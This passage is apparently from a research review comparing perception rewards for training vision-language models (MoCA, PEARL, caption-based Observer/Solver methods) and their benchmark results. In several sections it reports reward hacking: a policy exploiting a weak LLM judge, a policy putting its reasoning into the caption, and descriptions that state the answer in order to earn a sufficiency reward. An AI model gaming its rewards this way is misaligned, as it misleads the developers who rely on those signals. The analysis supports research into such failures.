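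When Miao and colleagues trained only the Solver, without the caption updates, the average was still 48.2. Learning to answer from captions therefore seems to contribute more than learning to write them. The full method reduced perception errors on WeMath by 39.2%, compared with 7.6% for GRPO, and reasoning errors by 23.8%. But it also writes a caption before answering at test time, which the GRPO model doesn't, and the team reports no error counts for the version without caption updates. The fall in perception errors could come partly from writing a caption first.

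The same team tested the finished 7-billion-parameter models from two other projects. Vision-SR1 averaged 44.9 and Perception-R1 45.5, no better than the team's own GRPO baseline. The models were trained on different data, so the comparison is weak evidence about the rewards themselves, but it shows how much a method's apparent advantage depends on who sets up the comparison.

### Would the description be enough for a reader who can't see?

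*Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence on whether this kind of test measures what it should. In its method, MoCA, the policy alternates between marked perception blocks, which should only report what is in the image, and reasoning blocks. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a text-only model with 14 billion parameters, then receives the question and all the perception blocks. If it answers correctly, the perception text counts as sufficient.

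To check these verdicts, the team took 979 perception texts written by its model and asked three people whether each text contained everything needed to deduce the correct answer. The text-only model agreed with the majority in 86.3% of cases. The majority judged 65.4% of the texts sufficient, so a model that called every text sufficient would have agreed that often. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement.

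| | People: sufficient | People: insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only model: sufficient | 550 | 44 |
| Text-only model: insufficient | 90 | 295 |

In two thirds of the disagreements, the text-only model failed to solve a problem that people considered solvable from the text. A stronger model would presumably make fewer of these errors. The other 44 cases, where insufficient text earned the reward anyway, are more worrying in training because a policy can learn to produce more of them. The figures come from one sample of texts, so a second sample from late in training would be needed to show whether the agreement held up.

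MoCA must also check whether the final answer is right, which isn't simple when answers can be whole sentences. The same 14-billion-parameter model does this by following a written procedure. It identifies the type of answer (number, short phrase, multiple choice or sentence), extracts the policy's answer, and applies the comparison rule for that type. Under the rule for numbers, for example, 9.5 million and 9,500,000 count as equal. Wang and colleagues tested the procedure on 273 answers chosen to be difficult, including correct answers in unusual wording and answers with subtle mistakes.

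| Way of checking answers | Accuracy | Same verdict in all five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed matching rules | 67.0% | 100% |
| Asking the model if the answers are equivalent | 79.1% | 78.6% |
| Following the written procedure | 91.9% | 92.3% |

The improvement from 79.1% to 91.9% comes entirely from the instructions, since the model is the same.

### Assigning the blame

An ordinary reward for the final answer penalises every token of a failed solution, even if the model read the image correctly and then made an arithmetic mistake. MoCA uses the sufficiency test to adjust this penalty. The reward is 1 for a correct answer plus 0.3 for sufficient perception text, and the advantage is the reward minus the group's average. When the answer is wrong, MoCA makes the penalty on the perception tokens 20% smaller if the text was sufficient and 20% larger if it wasn't. The table shows the adjustment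 for a group of four solutions with an average reward of 0.65.

| Final answer | Perception text | Reward | Advantage for reasoning | Advantage for perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Sufficient | 1.3 | +0.65 | +0.65 |
| Right | Insufficient | 1.0 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Wrong | Sufficient | 0.3 | −0.35 | −0.28 |
| Wrong | Insufficient | 0 | −0.65 | −0.78 |

MoCA reduces misplaced credit but does not eliminate it. In the second row, the perception text was insufficient, but training still makes it more likely because the adjustment applies only to wrong answers. In the third row, the text was good, but training still makes it somewhat less likely.

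The team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 45,000 questions and tested versions of the method on nine benchmarks. Each column below averages the scores on three of them. The first column covers small details in large images and infographics, the second covers long documents and slides, and the third covers subjects such as mathematics.

| Training | Fine detail | Documents | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
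| None (original model) | 73.8 | 34.0 | 48.0 |
| Answers only, simple LLM judge | 76.3 | 40.2 | 51.2 |
| Answers only, written procedure | 77.4 | 42.3 | 53.5 |
| With the perception reward | 80.0 | 43.7 | 53.1 |
| With the perception reward and adjusted penalties | 82.6 | 45.5 | 53.3 |

The perception reward and the adjusted penalties together added 5.2 points on fine detail and 3.2 on documents, and made no difference to reasoning. One would expect this pattern if the reward improved perception specifically, and it is better evidence of that than a higher overall average. But training on answers alone also helped with fine detail, which agrees with Ye and colleagues' finding that rewarding answers can teach perception when the questions call for it. The team reports that the policy learned to exploit the judge in the run with the simple judge.

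### When the description contains the answer

A policy that knows the question can make its description "sufficient" by stating the answer in it, so that the text-only reader only has to copy it. If the policy always does this, the reader is right exactly when the policy is right, and the perception reward is 1 for every correct solution and 0 for every wrong one. The total reward in MoCA is then 1.3 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which ranks solutions exactly as a reward for the answer alone would. The perception reward may be high, but it no longer provides a separate signal for perception.

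Xia and colleagues saw a version of this in a run with a weak penalty for drifting from the reference model. The policy put a short chain of reasoning where the caption should have been and left the reasoning section empty. Their caption-reading prompt therefore includes a filter. The reader must reply "Hacking Sample" if it finds answers, explanations or words such as "therefore" in the caption, and that reply counts as a wrong answer. The reader is the language part of the policy itself, a 3-billion-parameter model. The ablations don't include a run without the filter.

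*Seeing with You* reports the only direct test of a safeguard. Removing the leakage checker lowered the average score across eight benchmarks from 49.6 to 48.7, mostly because the WeMath score fell from 50.3 to 44.2. On two benchmarks, the model did slightly better without the checker. This suggests that leakage does some harm, but the result comes from one run and doesn't show how many captions leaked.

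The other methods have less protection against descriptions that state the answer. The prompt for Vision-SR1's second pass only requests an answer based on the description, and the team's test with Gemini also counts a description as complete if it states the answer. MoCA instructs the policy to use perception blocks only for extracting information and penalises perception text longer than about 800 tokens. A length limit can't prevent leakage, because an answer is usually shorter than the evidence for it.

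An example that Wang and colleagues present as a success shows the problem. The task is to identify which of four company logos is missing from a set of slides. The policy's perception text says that three of the four are present and AWS is missing, and adds that "AWS is the correct answer to the user's request", but it doesn't list the logos on each slide. The answer is right, but a reader can't tell from this text whether the model found the other three logos or guessed. None of the teams seems to have published a leakage rate, though counting sentences that state the answer in a sample of descriptions would be easy.

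Stricter filters can penalize accurate descriptions, because the evidence is sometimes the answer itself. If the question asks for the cost limit in a contract, a good description quotes the amount, which a strict checker may treat as leakage. But if the checker allows the quote, it can't distinguish an amount copied from the page from one the policy made up. The distinction between evidence and answer is clearer for problems with several steps, such as a geometry proof, where the description can give the lengths and leave the calculation for later.

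### Right answers from wrong descriptions

A description can also be sufficient without being true. The people who checked MoCA's perception texts saw the question, the correct answer and the text, but not the image. Their agreement with the text-only model shows that the model can tell whether the answer follows from the text, but doesn't show whether the text describes the image correctly.

A problem in the Visionary-R1 paper shows how a false description can be rewarded. A chart lists the number of boxes in each of a company's shipments, and the question is how many shipments had exactly 56. The correct answer is zero. The trained model copies the eleven numbers accurately, but a caption with eleven wrong numbers would have earned the same reward as long as none of them was 56. A false description can also be rewarded when two misreadings cancel out in a calculation, or when the reader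 guesses correctly on a multiple-choice question, a format that made up about 42% of Visionary-R1's training set.

Some questions can be answered without a description. Ye and colleagues tested two untrained models on ViRL39K, the set of questions used to train the Observer and Solver. Without the images, Google's Gemma 3 kept about three quarters of its accuracy on questions without answer options, and InternVL3-9B kept about half. If the Solver can answer a question without the caption, all four captions earn much the same reward, and the Observer learns little from them. CapRL filters out such questions before training, while Xia and colleagues combined their eleven datasets without filtering.

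To check their caption rewards, Miao and colleagues had GPT-5.5 look at the images for 200 training questions and rate how accurate and informative four captions per question were. The rank correlation between the ratings and the rewards was 0.51, and the two agreed on which of two captions was better 73.5% of the time. The reward therefore carries information about caption quality, but it often favours the worse caption. Miao and colleagues point out that a Solver that sees the image can succeed despite an incomplete caption, and a weak Solver can fail with a good one.

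The Observer's instructions allow it to leave out anything unrelated to the question. This is sensible for solving that problem, but it makes even a true and sufficient description a poor record of the image. For the chart of shipments, "no shipment had 56 boxes" would be sufficient, but one would have to ask about the other rows to find out whether the model had read them.

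## Do short visual questions with checkable answers work better?

The simplest way to find out whether a model has read part of a chart is to ask about that part. PEARL, a method from Zhang and colleagues, does this throughout training. Each mathematical or logical problem comes with a few short questions about its image, which the policy answers separately from the problem. The answers are mostly numbers, labels or single words, so a fixed rule can check them without a judge. Because the policy gives short answers instead of a description, padding and self-praise don't increase its reward.

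### From a problem to a checklist

Before training, GPT-4.1 receives each problem with its image and correct answer, and writes simpler questions about facts that the solution depends on. The guidelines describe four ways of deriving a question. One sample problem in the prompt concerns a triangle ABC with a right angle at C, where AC = 3 and AB = 5. Folding the triangle along a line from A to a point D on BC brings C onto a point E on AB, and the task is to find BD, which is 2.5. For this problem, the four patterns could produce the following questions:

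| Pattern | Source of the question | Possible question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct extraction | A fact that appears in the image or the problem | AC is ___ | 3 |
| Pattern summary | A structure that matters for the solution | After the fold, C lands on point ___ | E |
| Derived calculation | One step of inference | BC is ___ | 4 |
| Inverse from answer | A relation that follows from the correct answer | Is D closer to B or to C? | C |

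Under the prompt, each question should be short, test one basic skill, such as counting or reading a label, and have a single correct answer. Fill-in-the-blank is the default format, ahead of multiple choice and yes/no questions. The answer to a fill-in-the-blank question is usually harder to guess than the answer to a multiple-choice question with four options.

Some blanks are still easy to guess. Another sample in PEARL's prompt is a rhombus whose diagonals meet at point O, and the derived question asks for the name of that point. Geometry diagrams use O for this point so often that a model could answer without the image. CapRL filters out questions that a model can answer this way. PEARL's prompt instructs GPT-4.1 that every question must require checking the image, but the paper doesn't describe any test of whether the questions meet this requirement.

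### A low gate and a multiplier that only dampens

At each training step, the policy receives the image with all the questions in one prompt and answers them directly, without reasoning. It does this five times. Each set of answers earns the share that are right, and R̄_p is the average over the five sets. If R̄_p is 0, training skips the problem. Otherwise, the policy writes five solutions to the original problem, and a rule checks their final answers. GRPO converts these results into advantages A_r, which PEARL then scales:

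A_r ← A_r · min(R̄_p, 0.5)

The five sets of perception answers have advantages of their own, A_p, and the training objective adds the two parts:

J = J_GRPO(A_r) + λ · J_GRPO(A_p)

Here J_GRPO is the usual GRPO objective for the given advantages, and λ is 0.1.

Suppose there are three questions, so the five sets contain 15 answers. Suppose also that one of the five solutions is correct, which gives it an advantage of 2.0 before scaling.

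| Perception answers that are right | R̄_p | Multiplier | Scaled advantage of the correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 15 | 0 | Problem skipped | – |
| 1 of 15 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 7 of 15 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| 12 of 15 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 15 of 15 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

One right answer in 15 opens the gate, even if that answer was a guess. The multiplier does more to limit training on badly read images, but it is the same whether the policy gets 8 answers right or all 15.

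The multiplier never exceeds 0.5, so it can only shrink advantages. The paper describes it as amplifying reasoning anchored in perception, which is true only relative to other problems. Halving every advantage would change little by itself, because the team used the AdamW optimizer, which largely cancels a constant factor in the updates. The ratio between problems is what matters. In the example, a correct solution counts 7.5 times as much when the policy gets 12 perception answers right as when it gets one right.

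The multiplier is also the same for all five solutions to a problem. If one solution reads the diagram correctly and another misreads it but reaches the same number by luck, both receive the same advantage and multiplier. PEARL therefore reduces how much the policy learns from images it reads badly, but it doesn't favour solutions that read an image correctly over others for the same image.

In the perception part of the objective, by contrast, one right answer in 15 gives the set containing it an advantage of 2.0 and the other four sets −0.5. Multiplied by λ, the successful set's advantage is 0.2, which is more than the 0.13 for the correct solution. Training therefore concentrates on reading when the policy can barely read an image. But if every answer about an image is wrong, all five sets earn the same reward, and the policy learns nothing from that image until it has improved on others.

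PEARL also drops the penalty for drifting from the reference model and filters problems less strictly than DAPO. DAPO discards a problem when all solutions are right or all are wrong, but PEARL keeps it if some perception answers are right and some are wrong. Training still took less time than with DAPO on the same 16 GPUs, partly because the gate avoids generating solutions for images that the policy can't read.

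### Results on six benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues trained mainly on ViRL39K, a set of about 39,000 problems, and tested on six benchmarks of math and logic problems with images. The table gives the averages. Vision-SR1 rewards a description when the policy can reach the right answer from it.

| Starting model | Untrained | GRPO | Vision-SR1 | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 31.8 | 34.8 | 37.2 | 39.8 |
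| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.1 | 44.2 | 42.1 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52.6 | 54.6 | – | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.0 | 61.1 | – | 63.5 |

The 3-billion-parameter Visionary-R1, which also rewards descriptions that lead to the right answer, averaged 33.6, lower than plain GRPO. It was trained on different data, so its low score is weak evidence about the effect of rewarding descriptions.

DAPO is a fairer baseline than GRPO because, like PEARL, it drops the drift penalty and filters problems. It averaged 36.6 with 3 billion parameters and 45.1 with 7 billion, which is 3.2 and 2.8 points below PEARL. The closest competitor was PAPO, which compares the model's behaviour with and without part of the image masked. Its best version reached 39.2 with 3 billion parameters, only 0.6 points below PEARL, and 45.8 with 7 billion.

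PEARL's lead over GRPO shrinks to 1.4 points with 32 billion parameters. On Qwen3-VL-8B the lead is 2.4 points, but GRPO had made that model worse. PEARL scored only 1.5 points higher than the untrained model, and on DynaMath, one of the six benchmarks, it lowered the score from 50.1 to 47.8. The team limited responses to 2,048 tokens, and the stronger models often reached that limit before giving an answer, which counted as a failure in training. It is unclear whether PEARL would still help with a longer limit.

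Zhang and colleagues probably overstate PEARL's gain over GRPO on MathVerse. They give it as 6.6 points in the abstract and again in the version published at a conference in June 2026. In the results table, the 7-billion-parameter model scores 50.8 with PEARL and 46.4 with GRPO, a gain of 4.4. The paper's opening figure explains the difference, because it shows GRPO at 44.2 on MathVerse. That is also GRPO's average over all six benchmarks, so somebody may have copied the wrong number.

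PEARL also raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 62.1 to 68.0 on seven more general benchmarks, some of which focus on perception. The comparison doesn't include a model trained with GRPO, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the perception questions.

### Which part of the method does the work?

The team added PEARL's components to GRPO one step at a time, using the 7-billion-parameter model:

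| Version | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 44.2 |
| With perception questions | 45.8 |
| With the softer filter and no drift penalty as well | 46.7 |
| With the gate and the multiplier as well (full PEARL) | 47.9 |

The questions alone account for 1.6 of the 3.7 points. The gate and the multiplier add 1.2 points, but unevenly. They raise the MathVerse score from 47.8 to 50.8 and lower the score on LogicVista, a benchmark of logic puzzles, from 54.0 to 51.9.

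Changing λ, the weight of the perception part, gives a clearer picture:

| λ | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44.8 |
| 0.1 | 47.9 |
| 0.5 | 46.2 |
| 1 | 45.2 |

When λ is 0, the policy still answers the perception questions, and its answers presumably still control the gate and the multiplier, but it gets no reward for correct answers. Its average is then barely above GRPO's and slightly below DAPO's. The gate and the multiplier therefore seem to do little unless training also rewards correct perception answers.

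The gain depends on this weight, and with λ at 1 the average is almost the same as DAPO's. The team reports these scores on the same six benchmarks as its main results, so choosing the best setting probably raised the 47.9 figure slightly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such training is very sensitive to its settings. They report no repeated runs, so readers can't judge how much the averages vary by chance.

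In another experiment, they trained on perception questions alone, using two smaller sets of problems, Geo3K and MMK12:

| Reward | 3B, Geo3K | 3B, MMK12 | 7B, Geo3K | 7B, MMK12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 31.8 | 31.8 | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Perception questions only | 32.8 | 32.8 | 42.4 | 42.5 |
| Final answers only | 35.3 | 35.1 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| PEARL | 37.8 | 36.6 | 44.9 | 44.8 |

(For the 7-billion-parameter model on Geo3K, the paper prints 45.4 for PEARL, but the six scores in that row average 44.9.)

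Training the larger model to read diagrams made it better at solving problems, although it was not rewarded for solving them. On WeMath, it scored higher than when trained on final answers, with 46.8 against 44.5 after training on Geo3K and 43.9 against 41.1 after training on MMK12.

On MathVerse, however, training on perception questions alone lowered the score in three of the four runs, for example from 41.1 to 39.2 for the larger model on Geo3K. The scores fell even though the team used the version that removes the textual cues and leaves only the image, which should suit a model trained to read images. One possible reason is that the model practised answering without reasoning, and these problems need several steps.

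### Relevant questions did better than dense ones

PEARL argues that short questions give a cleaner signal than scoring a description. The experiment that comes closest to testing this compares two checklists. The first takes its questions from the original problems. For the second, a proprietary model wrote a detailed description of each image and then derived questions from the description and the image, which produced more questions per problem and covered finer details. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 47.9 with the first checklist and 45.5 with the second.

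A human check of the questions suggests why. According to a summary of the conference version by Zhang and colleagues, 60.78% of the questions on the dense checklist were irrelevant to the problem, compared with 5.53% of the questions drawn from the problems. If most of the questions are irrelevant, the perception reward mostly trains the policy to read details it doesn't need. The gate and the multiplier also become less informative, because a policy can score well on questions about the background and still misread an angle it needs to solve the problem.

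The result shows that relevance matters more than coverage for solving problems. It doesn't show that questions beat descriptions, because the policy answered short questions with checkable answers in both runs and no judge scored a description in either. The dense checklist still beat GRPO by 1.3 points.

### Reading correctly in one place and not in another

In PEARL, the policy answers the perception questions in one response and solves the problem in another, and the two responses don't have to agree. A policy could answer that an angle is 40° and then use 50° in its solution. If the final answer came out right anyway, training would reinforce that solution. Methods that reward a description for supporting the answer connect the two more closely, because the answer has to follow from what the policy wrote.

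There is some evidence that reading images better also helps a model solve problems. Zhang and colleagues sorted the trained model's mistakes on WeMath and found markedly fewer perception and reasoning errors, whereas GRPO had mainly reduced reasoning errors. This is better evidence than checklist scores would be, because the errors were in the solutions themselves. The team also shows that the policy solves a problem more often when it answers the perception questions well. That correlation is weaker evidence, because a cluttered diagram makes both tasks harder even if the solution doesn't use the earlier reading.

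The November 2025 paper does not include a run on blank images. Ye, Jiang and colleagues used such a run as a control to measure how much a model gains without visual information. A checklist with guessable answers, like the point O in the rhombus, could produce some of these gains.

The questions also cover little of the image. Zhang and colleagues say that a single problem contains only a limited number of facts worth asking about, and that the questions can't guarantee a complete understanding of the image. This narrow coverage is an advantage for solving the problem, as the dense checklist showed, but it would be a serious gap when training a captioner.

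GPT-4.1 also makes mistakes, and the human check found that 5.13% of the questions it drew from the problems were wrong. If each problem had three questions and the errors were independent, about 15% of the checklists would contain at least one wrong question.

Many of these errors are probably harmless. Suppose the answer key lists 8 where the image shows a 6. If the policy always answers 6, all five sets of answers lose the same amount of reward and the advantages don't change. The error matters when the policy sometimes reads the digit as 8, because training then reinforces the misreading.

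Outsiders can't easily measure how common such mistakes are, because the project's code repository, MiliLab's *PEARL*, lists the dataset as "Coming Soon". The repository also shows that most of the benchmarks scored by exact match had a second round of scoring, in which GPT-4.1 compared the model's answer with the correct one. Comparing two short answers is much easier than grading a description, but the results still depend on a language model judge, even though the training reward doesn't.

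### A caption did as well on the same data

No work published since then appears to replicate PEARL independently. The most useful comparison comes from Miao and colleagues, whose Observer writes a caption for a specific question and earns a reward when the Solver answers correctly. They started from the same models as PEARL and trained on the same ViRL39K problems. The table shows averages over PEARL's six benchmarks. The averages for Miao and colleagues are calculated from the individual scores in their paper.

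| Experiments | Method | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GRPO | 34.8 | 44.2 |
| | DAPO | 36.6 | 45.1 |
| | PEARL | 39.8 | 47.9 |
| Miao and colleagues | GRPO | 36.0 | 43.4 |
| | DAPO | 39.6 | 45.4 |
| | Observer and Solver | 41.2 | 47.9 |

The two methods perform equally well at 7 billion parameters, so a free-form caption can be as useful in training as a checklist if its reward comes from a checkable answer. This result is not evidence for an overall score from a judge, which neither group used.

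The rows for DAPO are a reason to be cautious about all these differences. In the experiments by Miao and colleagues, DAPO almost equals PEARL at 3 billion parameters, without any reward for perception. The groups used different batch sizes and numbers of samples, and such choices can evidently matter as much as the reward. PEARL does need less computation. It samples at most ten outputs per problem, five of them very short, while the other method samples four captions and 32 answers and needs a separate leakage checker.

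### Puzzles with a known transcription

In *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a checkable perception reward under cleaner conditions. They had a program draw images of two kinds of text puzzle, Sudoku and graph colouring. In graph colouring, connected points must have different colours and the solver should use as few colours as possible. The model first transcribes the image as a grid of digits or a list of connections, then solves the puzzle. A program can check the transcription exactly against the original text. To measure reasoning separately, the team gave the model the correct transcription and had it solve the puzzle from that.

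The researchers trained two models with about 2 billion parameters on both puzzles. In all four cases, rewarding only the solution improved reasoning more than perception. One possible cause was that the transcription made up only about 2% of the tokens in a response, but giving those tokens more weight in GRPO made the results worse. When the transcription tokens received half the total weight, one model's transcription accuracy on graph colouring was 2.2%, compared with 22.6% under ordinary training.

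The reward was the better explanation. It had a correlation of 0.65 to 1.00 with correct reasoning, but only 0.34 to 0.43 with correct transcription. A policy that transcribes the puzzle perfectly gets no reward if it then fails to solve it, and a policy that misreads a connection can still produce a valid colouring.

Adding a reward for an exact transcription raised accuracy on the whole task by up to 6.0 points. A moderate weight usually worked best because perception improved at the expense of reasoning. This fits the results for λ in PEARL. Wu and colleagues also tried substitutes for the exact check, such as scores from a teacher model. The best substitute gained 2.2 points, and substitutes that tracked the true accuracy of the transcriptions more closely generally improved perception more. On three benchmarks with more realistic images, the gain from a perception reward was at most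 1.3 points.

This is the cleanest evidence that a checkable reward for perception helps, and that how much it helps depends on the quality of the check. PEARL compares answers by an exact rule, but its answer key comes from a model, so its check falls between the exact transcription and the substitutes. Few real images have a complete transcription that a program could use instead.

### Questions without checked answers

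Answer keys would be unnecessary if asking questions were enough to make a model look more carefully. *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (Amjith, 2026) tested this idea with Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The policy wrote its own sub-questions and answered them before giving a final answer. It received a reward of 1 if the response contained at least one sub-question with an answer and the final answer was right, and −1 otherwise. Nothing checked the answers to the sub-questions.

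On 500 questions about photographs, the model scored 52.2%, compared with 51.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 46.8% before training. The 0.6-point gain over ordinary reinforcement learning amounts to three questions, well within chance. On simple scenes of geometric shapes, the model trained on photographs did worse when it wrote sub-questions, scoring 81.0% compared with 97.6% when it answered directly. Amjith's test is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but it gives no reason to expect PEARL's gains without PEARL's answer key.

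### Checking the facts inside a solution

*Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) addresses the gap between the perception answers and the solution by checking the solution itself. It uses a process reward model, which assesses the intermediate steps of a response instead of only its result. The model checks the reasoning for visual claims that the image doesn't support, so that training can penalise the words containing the error instead of the whole response. This method could catch the mistake in a solution that used 50° for a 40° angle, which could earn full reward under PEARL.

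*Grounding the Score* (2026) has the policy state the visual fact each step relies on, such as "the radius is 2", or state that the step relies on none. A separate model extracts facts from the image, and the method compares the two lists. If they disagree, the method gives less weight to the scores for steps that depend on the image. It uses these scores to choose the best of several finished solutions and to locate errors. A policy trained on the scores would have an incentive to omit facts that could lower its score, and the paper audits how often policies omit them.

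Both methods connect perception to the solution more closely than PEARL does, but they again need a model to interpret free-form text and compare it with the image. PEARL avoids this during training because GPT-4.1 has already written the questions and answers, so the rule only has to compare two short answers.
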